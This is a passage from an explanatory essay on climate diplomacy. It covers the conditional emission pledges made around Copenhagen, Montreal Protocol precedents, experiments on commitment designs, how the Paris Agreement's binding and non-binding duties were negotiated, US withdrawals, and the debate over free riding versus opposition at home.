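- Developing countries would report on their actions every two years, subject to "international consultations and analysis". Actions that rich countries paid for would face full international verification.
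- Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020.

Copenhagen's main innovation was its pledges. *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Copenhagen*, by the American climate policy group C2ES, calls them the first explicit emissions pledges from all major economies, including China. China and India formally joined the Accord in March 2010, and by Harvard Kennedy School's count, 140 countries supported it within a year. Six years after Copenhagen, governments based the Paris Agreement on self-chosen pledges of this kind.

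The conference did not settle the argument over Kyoto and extended both tracks for another year. Third World Network reported that Wen, in letters after the conference, insisted that the next talks follow the Bali plan and its two sets of draft texts. The United States and China therefore went back to negotiating under the same division as before Copenhagen, when they had failed to reach a deal.

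## Did promises to cut more if others did ever work?

Around the time of Copenhagen, several governments pledged to cut emissions by a certain amount regardless of what others did, and by more if other countries did something comparable. A conditional pledge like this should suit a country in an assurance game, which is willing to cut emissions but not alone. The country risks very little, since it owes the extra cut only if the others act.

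The table covers four of these pledges, all for 2020. The conditions come from the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2011), and the last column gives each government's final target.

| | Without conditions | With conditions | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30%, as part of a global and comprehensive agreement, if other developed countries commit to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries "contribute adequately" according to their responsibilities and capabilities | 20% |
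| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15%, under a global agreement in which major developing economies commit to "substantially restraining" emissions and advanced economies make commitments comparable to Australia's; 25%, under a deal capable of holding greenhouse gases in the air to 450 parts per million or less | 5% |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40%, under a global and comprehensive agreement in which major emitters agree on cuts in line with a 2°C limit on warming | 30% |
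| Japan | None | 25% below 1990, under a "fair and effective" framework in which all major economies take part and agree on ambitious targets | 3.8% below 2005 |

Switzerland, Iceland, Liechtenstein and New Zealand did not move to their higher targets. The first three made offers in nearly the same words as the EU's. New Zealand attached five conditions to its offer, including good rules for counting forests and full access to a carbon market.

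### Who decided whether the conditions were met?

The EU offered to cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% if others also cut more, and it judged for itself whether they had met that condition. Its heads of government confirmed the condition in December 2008. In May 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded in *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* that it was "clearly not met". The Commission also showed that the bigger cut had become much cheaper. In 2008 it had expected the 20% cut to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. After the recession it expected a 20% cut to cost €48 billion and a 30% cut to cost €81 billion, at most €11 billion more than its original estimate for 20%.

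In October 2010, national ministers in the Council of the European Union resolved to keep examining the options. The EU never raised the target, because Copenhagen had produced no new agreement, according to Climate Policy Info Hub. EU emissions were nevertheless a little over 30% below 1990 levels in 2020. The pandemic contributed to the drop, but emissions were already about a quarter below 1990 levels in 2019.

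Australia had the most detailed conditions and the only independent judge. Its Climate Change Authority, a public body that advised the government, went through them in *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) and reached three verdicts:

- Australia's conditions for going beyond 5% had been met. All the major emitters had put forward targets, and governments had agreed on ways to check them.
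- It was unclear whether the conditions for 15% had been met. One of them required advanced economies to cut their combined emissions to 15 to 25% below 1990 levels, and estimates of what they had pledged ranged from 12 to 18%.
- The conditions for 25% had not been met.

Several business groups disagreed with the first verdict, mainly because big developing countries had not committed to restrain their emissions substantially. The Authority replied that such a commitment was a condition for a 15% cut, not for going beyond 5%.

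The Authority noted that Australia had promised to tell other governments by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target. The target stayed at 5%. The government of the day was trying to abolish the Authority, so it was unlikely to take its advice. Staying at 5% didn't break a promise, because the policy said only that Australia would not go above 5% "until" the conditions were met, and did not say that it would do so afterwards.

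Norway, like the EU, decided for itself whether its condition had been met. In early 2014 the Climate Change Authority still listed Norway's 40% offer as conditional, and Norway kept its 30% target for 2020. Norway expected to get about a third of the 30% cut from credits bought abroad and similar schemes, according to UNFCCC's *Quantified economy-wide emission reduction targets by developed country Parties to the Convention* (2012). A 40% cut would have required "considerable use" of credits, so Norway was largely offering to spend more money.

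Japan had named no lower target to use if other major economies didn't join. In November 2013, after the Fukushima disaster, it replaced its 25% target with a cut of 3.8% from 2005 levels, which was an increase of about 3% from 1990 levels. The government's main reason was the loss of nuclear power, so it might well have dropped the 25% target even if every major economy had joined.

### Why the offers moved nobody

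Most of these conditions depended on the word "comparable", which had no agreed meaning. The United States offered a 17% cut from 2005 levels, and the EU offered a 20% cut from 1990 levels. EU emissions had already fallen 7% between 1990 and 2005, so the EU's target was a 14% cut from 2005, less than the American one. Measured from 1990, the American target was a cut of only about 2% in fossil CO2, about a tenth of the EU's. Each side could therefore correctly claim to be offering the larger cut by choosing its base year.

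The UNFCCC confirmed in 2012 that its members had not agreed on a method for comparing efforts. It said national circumstances differed so much that a comparison was "hardly possible" except in a highly simplified form. Without an agreed method or anyone to rule on the question, each government decided for itself whether others had done enough, and a government that did not want to pay for a bigger cut had an incentive to decide that they hadn't.

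The EU wanted developed countries as a group to cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels, and developing countries to end up 15 to 30% below their expected emissions. By the Climate Change Authority's estimates, China's target came closer to this than the rich countries' pledges did. The Authority estimated that China's carbon intensity target would put its emissions 14 to 22% below what they would otherwise have been, while the rich countries' pledges added up to a cut of at most 18%. The estimate for China somewhat overstates its effort, because it depends on a forecast of what China would have done anyway, and China was already on course for a large part of its target. But the EU's condition would probably have failed even if China had done what the EU asked.

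Governments also made their conditions depend on each other. Canada promised to match whatever target the United States passed into law. The American target depended on a climate bill, which failed in the Senate in 2010. Russia's target depended partly on all major emitters accepting binding obligations. Australia, Japan, Norway and the EU were each waiting for a group of countries that included the other three. All these conditions could have been met if everyone had moved together, but nobody had the job of working out whether a set of commitments would satisfy them all and announcing it.

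Even a clear offer from the EU would have been too small to change much. By its own figures, the EU emitted 5.66 billion tonnes in 1990, so cutting an extra 10 percentage points would have removed 566 million tonnes a year. China's emissions grew by about 450 million tonnes a year between 2005 and 2015, so the EU's extra cut would have offset about 15 months of that growth. Norway's extra 10 points came to about 4 million tonnes, less than China emitted in four hours in 2015.

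The campaign group Sandbag argued that the EU's offer of a 30% cut was not an attractive enough "carrot" to get tougher cuts from China and the United States. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, similarly estimated that a cut by one big emitter would lower the others' costs, but probably not enough to change anyone's policy significantly. By 2012 AOSIS, the alliance of small island states, was urging rich countries to drop the conditions and make the cuts.

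The Kyoto Protocol shows that conditional promises can work when they are precise. Each country that ratified it was in effect promising to accept its limit if enough others did too. "Enough" meant countries that produced 55% of Annex I emissions, a threshold anyone could check. When Russia ratified, the limits became law for all of them without another decision. But the condition did not name the United States or China, so it could be met without them.

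### Ten years' grace

The 1987 Montreal Protocol handled the problem of who goes first differently. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Lin and Buhi say the United States was instrumental in the diplomacy behind it.

Article 5 of that treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Members later tightened the limits for everyone. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, with small exceptions, while developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 and end it by 2010.

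Article 4 also required members to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers, the kind of penalty found in an assurance game. This penalty alone did not bring in every country. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for phasing out the chemicals.

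For the first ten years, developing countries have no limit under either a delay with a date or an open exemption. The two differ if later talks produce no agreement. Kyoto left China exempt until it agreed otherwise, so China benefited from a stalemate. Under Montreal, the limit would take effect on schedule unless governments agreed to change it, so a stalemate favored those who wanted the limit.

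Setting a date for developing countries' limits to begin also helps with carbon leakage. If a factory lasts 30 years, moving it to a country with a ten-year delay avoids limits for only ten of them, which may not be worth the cost of moving. If the exemption has no end date, the owner can hope to avoid limits for all 30. By the time developing countries have to act, they can also see whether rich countries have kept their word, which is what Brazil's delegate had wanted at Kyoto.

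In 1988 the US Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which gave poorer countries extra time to comply. Nine years later, in the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, it opposed a similar delay for climate. Senators evidently didn't object to such delays on principle, but CFCs were a much easier problem than coal. A small number of companies made them, substitutes were on the way, and American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the cost, even if it acted alone. On that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs.

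At Kyoto, New Zealand proposed that developing countries accept binding limits at a later, fixed date. The proposal included no penalty for staying out and no fund, and the developing countries rejected it. The Montreal Protocol therefore does not prove that such a delay would have saved Kyoto.

### Testing better promises in the laboratory

Economists have looked for designs that would work better than the pledges of 2009. Most of their experiments use a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Suppose ten players have $10 each, and the organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in $1 gets back only 20 cents of it, so a selfish player puts in nothing. If everyone does that, each player goes home with $10 instead of the $20 they would have had if everyone had put in all their money.

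MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2015), in *Price carbon — I will if you will*, proposed that countries negotiate one common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, instead of separate targets. In the game, this could mean that each player names an amount and everyone must pay the lowest amount named. A player who raises the lowest figure by $1 pays $1 more but gets back $2, because the other nine pay more too, so it is in everyone's interest to name $10. The drawback is that the least willing player sets the level for all, and in climate talks that might be an oil exporter that wants no limits.

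In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea with human players. The players faced different costs and benefits from cooperating and could choose whether to take part. Groups that negotiated a uniform commitment cooperated more than groups that negotiated individual commitments or a package tailored to each player. This held both when the experimenters enforced the commitments and when players could break them, although enforcement helped.

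*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) studied the looser system in which players set their own pledges and others review them. The review affected the group's goals and the players' pledges more than their payments. Players pledged more when others reviewed them, but any increase in what they paid was fairly small.

*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) reports the experiment closest to the EU's offer. Each group had a leader, who could promise to contribute more under certain conditions, and three followers. The leader's promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if keeping it made a substantial difference to the followers. Even then, it had a significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. Keeping the EU's offer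 probably would not have made a substantial difference, at least to countries as large as China and the United States.

### Three countries and a rule for each

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to keep governments from waiting for each other to act. Each country would file a rule that says how much it will cut for a given level of cuts by others. A fixed procedure would then find the largest set of cuts that all the rules allow, and those cuts would become binding at once.

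Suppose three countries file these rules, in millions of tonnes a year. "The others" means the other two countries' cuts added together.

| Country | Lower offer | Higher offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 if the others cut at least 6 | 10 if the others cut at least 12 |
| B | 6 if the others cut at least 8 | 8 if the others cut at least 18 |
| C | 4 if the others cut at least 10 | None |

To find the outcome, start with everyone's best offer and reduce any cut whose condition fails:

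1. At the start, A cuts 10, B cuts 8 and C cuts 4. B wanted 18 from the others but gets only 14, so it falls back to 6.
2. A now gets 6 + 4 = 10 from the others. It wanted 12, so it falls back to 5.
3. B now gets 5 + 4 = 9, which is enough for its lower offer. C gets 5 + 6 = 11, which is also enough, and A still gets 10. Nobody has to change again.

A must therefore cut 5 million tonnes, B 6 million and C 4 million, for a total of 15 million. Making no cuts at all would also have satisfied the three rules, and countries that wait for each other can stay at zero indefinitely. The procedure avoids this by starting from the highest cuts and working down.

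But the result can be fragile. If C had asked for 12 million tonnes instead of 10, it would have dropped out at the third step. B would then have got only 5 from the others and dropped out too, leaving A with no partners and C with none of the 15.

In theory, rational governments that can talk beforehand should settle on a set of conditional offers in which no group of them could do better by changing its own. Heitzig and colleagues tested a version of the mechanism with learning computer programs. In a simple game with two countries, each would cut its emissions by 30% without a deal, while 60% would be best for both. The programs achieved only about half of the possible gain from a deal, which the researchers blamed on the learning method. Trials in a more realistic model of the world economy were inconclusive. The mechanism is promising in theory, but there is little evidence for it so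 far.

Countries could adopt the proposal without a treaty by each passing its rule as an ordinary law, which would take effect when other countries' laws met its conditions. In the United States, this would avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties, but the law would still have to pass the Senate, where Obama's climate bill failed, and a later Congress could repeal it. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations. They acknowledge that countries already cutting without conditions may be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer.

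### What players in a laboratory don't have to deal with

Players in these games decide alone, in minutes, and with a few dollars at stake. They usually know exactly what everyone has paid, and in some versions the software makes them keep their promises. Governments negotiate for years over figures they dispute, and they can leave a treaty, as Canada did. The games also use small groups in which no player is as dominant as the United States and China are in world emissions.

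The most serious omission may be voters and legislatures. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries, including the United States, China and India. They described a foreign country's hypothetical pledge and asked people how much their own country should cut. People wanted slightly bigger cuts at home only when the pledge was unconditional and went beyond what they already favoured. Conditional pledges had no such effect.

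People also preferred their own country to act without conditions, at least up to the level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming. They favoured making any pledge beyond that conditional, perhaps because they did not want to do more than their fair share. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges are better suited to winning support at home than to getting other countries to do more.

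People don't have to act on their survey answers, and Chinese negotiators don't have to follow a poll. The senators who voted 95–0 in 1997 did care what China did. But the EU's offer fits the conclusion fairly well. It got nothing from China or the United States, but at home it let European leaders promise 30% to voters who wanted deeper cuts and 20% to industries that wanted smaller ones.

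## How did Paris get agreement without binding targets?

Around the time of Copenhagen, several governments had offered to do more once others did, and most were still waiting. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 let each country choose its own target and gave none a legal duty to meet it, so no government had to go first. The negotiations took four years, and at several points governments agreed only because they chose wording that each side could interpret as it liked.

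### "Applicable to all Parties"

In December 2011, governments meeting in Durban, South Africa, agreed to negotiate a new deal by 2015. The EU and the small island states wanted a treaty because the Copenhagen Accord had no legal force. According to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Warsaw* (2013), the Durban package also extended the Kyoto Protocol through 2020, which developing countries wanted.

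India insisted on leaving room for an ordinary conference decision, which generally binds nobody. The conference ran more than 36 hours over before governments settled on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky (2016) points out in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that the last option had no accepted meaning. The EU could read it as a treaty, and India could read it as a decision that countries would back with their own laws.

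The next few words, "applicable to all Parties", mattered more to the dispute over who should be bound first. In the Berlin Mandate of 1995, governments ruled out new commitments for developing countries before talks began. At Durban they included no such exemption and mentioned neither the convention's lists of countries nor common but differentiated responsibilities. The wording still didn't guarantee that China would have the same duties as the United States, because a rule can apply to everyone and require more of some countries. The new deal would also be "under the Convention", so developing countries could keep arguing that the convention's division between them and developed countries still held.

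Two years later, in Warsaw, governments discussed what each country should bring to Paris. China and other large developing countries wanted rich countries to submit "commitments" and everyone else to submit "actions". The United States proposed "contributions" for all, and governments accepted this on the condition that it was "without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". They invited each country to submit its "nationally determined" contribution by the end of March 2015 if it was ready. Sterk, of Germany's Wuppertal Institute, noted that many rich and developing countries wanted an international process for assessing whether the offers were fair and sufficient. A bloc of developing countries wanted the process to cover only Annex I countries, and the conference did not set one up.

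Letting each country set its own target spared governments from bargaining over each other's numbers, as they had at Kyoto. A minister could arrive in Paris with a figure the cabinet had already approved. But nobody was responsible for making the figures add up to any particular limit on warming.

### Two presidents in Beijing

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced their countries' contributions together in the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*. The United States intended to cut its emissions 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and planned to get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. The White House's *FACT SHEET* noted that China had never before agreed to a peak.

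Obama could pursue his target without a climate bill because the White House had based it on cuts it thought possible under existing law. Applied to fossil CO2 alone, the target comes to about 4.2 to 4.4 billion tonnes a year. The United States emitted 4.6 billion tonnes in 2024, and its emissions rose again in 2025, so it missed the target by that measure.

China promised a date for its emissions to peak but did not limit how high they could go. Between 2015 and 2024, its annual fossil emissions grew by about half of what the United States emits in a year, and this growth was consistent with its promise.

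Acting at the same time helped both presidents. Each country had spent years using the other's inaction to justify its own, and now neither president's critics could easily accuse him of acting alone. Other governments also found it harder to hold back, since the two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gases. More than 180 countries had submitted contributions by the time the Paris conference opened, though many would presumably have done so anyway after the Warsaw invitation.

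Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, called the U.S.-China deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). American critics could fairly object that China would be free to increase its emissions for about another 15 years while the United States cut its own.

The two presidents also added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this wording, a country's duties could change as it grew richer, regardless of which list it had been on in 1992. Governments adopted nearly the same words in Paris.

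### Which duties bind

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. To enter into force, it needed 55 members that together produced 55% of world emissions. It met that threshold in less than a year and entered into force on 4 November 2016. Kyoto's threshold, which counted only Annex I emissions, took almost seven years to reach.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but many of its provisions create no legal duty. A provision's legal force usually depends on its verb. "Shall" creates an obligation, "should" a recommendation, and "will" an expectation. The table is based mainly on Bodansky's analysis.

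| What a country is to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|
| Submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years | Yes |
| Report its emissions and its progress towards its NDC | Yes |
| Pursue measures at home "with the aim of achieving" its NDC | Yes, but loosely worded |
| Make each NDC stronger than the last | Expected ("will") |
| Adopt an absolute target for its whole economy | Recommended for developed countries, encouraged for developing ones |
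| Achieve its NDC | No |

Under the Paris Agreement, a government that promises a 30% emissions cut, tries to achieve it and honestly reports a cut of only 5% has broken no obligation. It would break one if it achieved the full 30% but never filed a report.

The EU wanted more, but it knew it could not get a duty to "achieve" NDCs because the United States, China and India had all rejected Kyoto-style targets. It therefore asked for a duty to "implement" them, which would have obliged governments to carry out their plans but not to guarantee the result. The United States refused because it thought this was too close to "achieve", though it joined the EU in supporting strict duties to submit and report.

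This system of self-chosen targets, with reports and no penalty for missing them, is known as pledge and review. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, describes a five-year cycle:

1. Each country submits an NDC.
2. Experts check its progress reports, and other governments question it about them.
3. All members take stock of how far their combined efforts fall short of the agreement's goals, as they first did in 2023.
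4. Each country submits a new NDC in the light of that.

The Paris Agreement's goals are to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. A committee of 12 oversees compliance, but it is there to help countries and cannot punish them.

Governments have not kept to even all the binding parts. They decided in Paris that new NDCs would be due nine to twelve months before the relevant conference, which made those for 2035 due by February 2025. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, reports that 167 members had submitted theirs by then. More than two dozen were at least 21 months late with one of their few legal obligations. The draft also lists 140 first progress reports, with the second ones due a few weeks later.

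### One word on the last afternoon

The wording mattered so much to the American delegation because Obama could not hope for 67 Senate votes and needed an agreement he could join on his own authority. Bodansky explains that a president could accept procedural duties such as reporting, duties the Senate had already approved in the 1992 convention, and duties that matched existing American law. A binding emissions target was none of these. In October 2015, the State Department told the chair of the Senate's foreign relations committee that it was not seeking one.

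The French hosts released what they called the final text on Saturday 12 December. Lederman (2015) recounts in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that the American delegation then noticed a problem in Article 4.4, under which developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". Earlier drafts had used "should", and tired staff had reportedly put in the wrong word.

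John Kerry, who had argued for a binding treaty in the Senate's 1997 debate, was now secretary of state. He recalled saying when he saw the sentence, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The United States would not support the agreement if the sentence stayed. The French reportedly warned him that reopening the text could wreck the deal, since India and others also wanted changes. But they accepted that the word was a mistake and changed it back to "should".

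With "shall", Article 4.4 would have required the United States to adopt an absolute emissions target, but the country could have chosen the target's size and would not have been obliged to meet it. This would still have been a new binding duty for developed countries only, which the Senate had voted 95–0 against. Kerry also said the correction to "should" honored "what we promised to Congress".

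Lederman asked Bodansky online how much the change mattered. Bodansky (2015) replied in *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* that he saw little practical difference, except that Obama would be able to join. Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote.

### What became of the two lists

The convention's lists still exist, but the Paris Agreement does not use them. It refers to "developed" and "developing" countries without defining either. Each country in effect classifies itself when it chooses its NDC.

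The old division between developed and developing countries survives most clearly over money. Developed countries must still help pay for climate action in developing countries, a duty that dates from 1992, but no amount is binding. Other countries are encouraged to contribute. China therefore keeps one of the main advantages of being a developing country, even though it emits more per person than the EU.

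The reporting rules are the same for every country, with some flexibility for developing countries that lack the means to meet them. A country that wants this flexibility has to explain what it can't do and when it expects to be able to. Accepting these rules was a considerable concession by China, which had nearly fallen out with the United States at Copenhagen over whether outsiders could assess its actions at all. Smaller developing countries had helped by negotiating more flexibly than China, India and Brazil, as C2ES had observed in Warsaw.

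### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the agreement's goals each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The October 2026 edition projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep all their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The table gives the shortfall in 2035 from UNEP's summary, as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The shortfall figures assume that poorer countries also carry out their conditional pledges, which usually depend on receiving aid.

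| | Cut in world emissions, 2025 to 2035 | Shortfall in 2035 (billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if fully kept | 11–15% | |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 24% | 6 |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 45% | 16 |

The 16 billion tonnes would have been 25 billion by the previous year's standard. UNEP has given up on limiting warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it, and its new path peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. Returning to 1.5°C would mean removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. The UN's climate secretariat expects the pledges to cut emissions even less, by only 6% by 2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The secretariat's figure is smaller partly because it measures from 2019, when emissions were lower.

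The outlook has improved since 2015, though. Projected warming under current policies has fallen from just below 4°C to just below 3°C, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*, a summary of UNEP's 2025 Emissions Gap Report. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. It is hard to know how much of this is due to Paris. Solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, largely because they became cheap, and UNEP warns that its own methods have changed over the decade.

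China made the most significant new pledge. On 24 September 2025, Xi told a UN summit that by 2035 China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak, and would try to do better. At Copenhagen China had offered only to lower its carbon intensity, and in 2014 only to stop its CO2 emissions from growing. The 2025 pledge was its first promise of an absolute cut, and it covered the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Article 4.4 encourages developing countries to move towards targets of this kind but does not require them to.

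The cut is modest. If fossil CO2 peaked near its 2024 level of 13.1 billion tonnes, a cut of 7 to 10% would still leave about 12 billion, far more than the United States has ever emitted in a year. Xi didn't specify the peak's year or level, and a higher peak would make the target easier to meet. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* coverage, UNEP thought in 2025 that the peak might come that year, five years ahead of the 2014 promise.

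### Out, in and out again

By the time Xi made that promise, the United States was already leaving the Paris Agreement for the second time. President Donald Trump had announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but a member could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. The United States was therefore out only from 4 November 2020 to 19 February 2021, when it rejoined under President Joe Biden. Biden promised to cut emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030, and in December 2024 added a target of 61–66% for 2035.

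Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement within days. The three-year bar had long passed, so the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Three weeks earlier, he had announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). As of December 2026, the country is outside the Paris Agreement but still a member of the convention.

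Leaving the convention may be harder to undo than leaving the Paris Agreement, as Resources' *If/Then* argues. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree over whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still count or a new two-thirds vote would be needed.

Approval by 67 senators would probably have made the Paris Agreement more awkward to leave, but it would not have ruled out these exits. Obama bypassed the Senate when he joined, so a later president could leave without its consent. Yet Trump also withdrew from the 1992 convention without asking the Senate, which had approved it.

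No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the United States left for the second time, Friedman reported in the New York Times article *The United States officially leaves the Paris Climate Agreement*. It is harder to establish whether others weakened their pledges in response, because nobody knows what they would have promised otherwise. In 2026, UNEP raised its projection of warming under the pledges by 0.1°C, but it attributed the increase to the loss of the American pledge and to revised data on past emissions. It also found that the other large economies had all cut their emissions or slowed their emissions growth in 2025, while American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's.

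The climate scientist Bill Hare told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that American diplomats were pressing other countries to pull back. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that governments at Antalya failed to agree on a proposed "pact", but they had also failed to agree on many things when the United States was a member. So far there has been no retreat like the one from Kyoto, when Canada withdrew and Japan refused a second target, both citing American absence. One likely reason is that governments choose their own pledges, so a pledge requires little that they weren't already willing to do.

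### How free are governments to choose?

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over the climate. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges were unanimous, but the opinion is not itself binding.

They found that governments do not have complete freedom over their NDCs. Each pledge has to be as ambitious as the country can manage and stronger than the one before, which turns what Bodansky had called an expectation into something close to a duty. Together, the pledges have to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and governments must make a serious effort to carry them out. States outside the climate treaties still have a general duty not to cause significant harm to the environment, so withdrawing does not free the United States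 from all obligation.

The pledges of 2026 plainly fail the test of being sufficient together. But the judges gave no formula for dividing the shortfall, so it is hard to show that any particular government is at fault, and nobody has the power to reject China's pledged cut of 7 to 10% as too low. The Oxford law professor Lavanya Rajamani argues that the court made the duties stronger and more precise on paper, but that governments still largely control how others review them, which could limit the practical effect.

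### Could Paris have been binding?

Critics thought governments had given up too much. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called the agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions", and the legal scholar Richard Falk called it voluntary. Bodansky replies that they are wrong about the law because the duties to submit targets and report on progress are legally binding. He concedes that nobody can be certain how much it matters that the targets themselves are not binding.

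There are reasons to think legal force matters. A government that needs its parliament's approval has to win support at home first, and officials may take a legal duty more seriously than a promise. Other countries also tend to judge a broken treaty more harshly. The EU wanted a duty to implement NDCs for these reasons. The United States answered that fewer countries would join if their targets were binding, and that those that did would promise less for fear of failing.

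Kyoto's history supports the American answer. Its second round of binding targets covered only a small share of world emissions. China and India opposed binding targets as firmly as the US Senate did, so a more cooperative Senate would not have been enough to get a treaty that bound all three countries. In 2015, the major emitters almost certainly could not have agreed on a treaty that bound them all.

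UNEP's figures also suggest that making the pledges binding would have achieved less than critics hoped. If every government kept its pledge in full, warming in 2100 would be 2.6°C instead of the 2.8°C expected under current policies. That difference of about 0.2°C is a quarter of the reduction needed to limit warming to 2°C. The rest of the gap exists because governments promised too little, and legal force would not have made their pledges more ambitious.

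The EU's proposed duty to implement NDCs may have been the only stronger option within reach, but including it would have meant losing Obama's signature. In 2015 the Europeans had just watched China, alongside Obama, promise for the first time that its emissions would peak, and they could not know whether China would keep that promise without him. Losing his signature may look less serious in hindsight, since the United States has now left the agreement twice.

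## Was fear of going first the real obstacle?

Under the Paris Agreement each government sets its own target, so none has to go first, but governments have promised much less than their shared goals require. The usual explanation for weak climate policy is that countries hold back because others might free ride on their cuts. That could mean they sincerely fear going first, or that they would do little even if others cut. Some political scientists doubt that either motive mattered much, and think governments did little because the industries that stood to lose were powerful at home.

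### The case for conflict at home

The main challenge to the usual account is Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argue that climate policy depends on political contests within each country. Such policy costs coal companies, their workers and heavy energy users a lot of money, while makers of clean technology and people at risk from floods and heat stand to gain. A country gets a strong policy when those who gain have more political power than those who lose, whatever other countries are doing.

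Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free riding shaped climate policy, governments would do more when others did more, less when others did less, and very little without a treaty to protect them from free riders. They found little sign of either pattern in policy data, archives and interviews with insiders. Governments adopted policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without a treaty. Finland and Norway, for example, began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the climate convention existed.

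They also argued that much of the usual evidence for free riding fits their account just as well. A government that hopes to benefit from other countries' cuts will refuse to limit coal, but so will a government that needs votes from coal-mining districts.

### What would a free rider do?

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free riding imply neither pattern, so the evidence doesn't test whether countries free ride.

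Suppose each tonne of emissions a country cuts is worth $30 to that country and another $30 to the rest of the world. The first tonnes are cheap to cut and later ones cost more. The country will make every cut that costs less than $30 and then stop. It will do this even without a treaty, and whether or not other countries act, because a cut that costs $40 still brings it only $30. But it is still free riding, since the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $60.

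Free riding can also explain why countries rarely retaliate when others pollute. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* points out that a government harms itself and every country that kept its word if it responds to a broken pledge by burning more coal. In trade, by contrast, a government can close its market to the offender alone.

The same paper compares the climate treaties with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced ozone-destroying chemicals. It finds no measurable effect of Kyoto or Paris on members' emissions, although Maamoun had found a reduction of about 7% for Kyoto with a similar method. But HFC emissions fell sharply in the countries that joined Kigali. The paper attributes the drop to the Montreal system, which lets members punish an offender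 without hurting everyone else. This is fairly good evidence that free riding matters, since a different penalty seems to have changed what governments did. However, only a few chemical companies make HFCs, and some of them had substitutes to sell, so governments also faced much less opposition at home than they do over coal.

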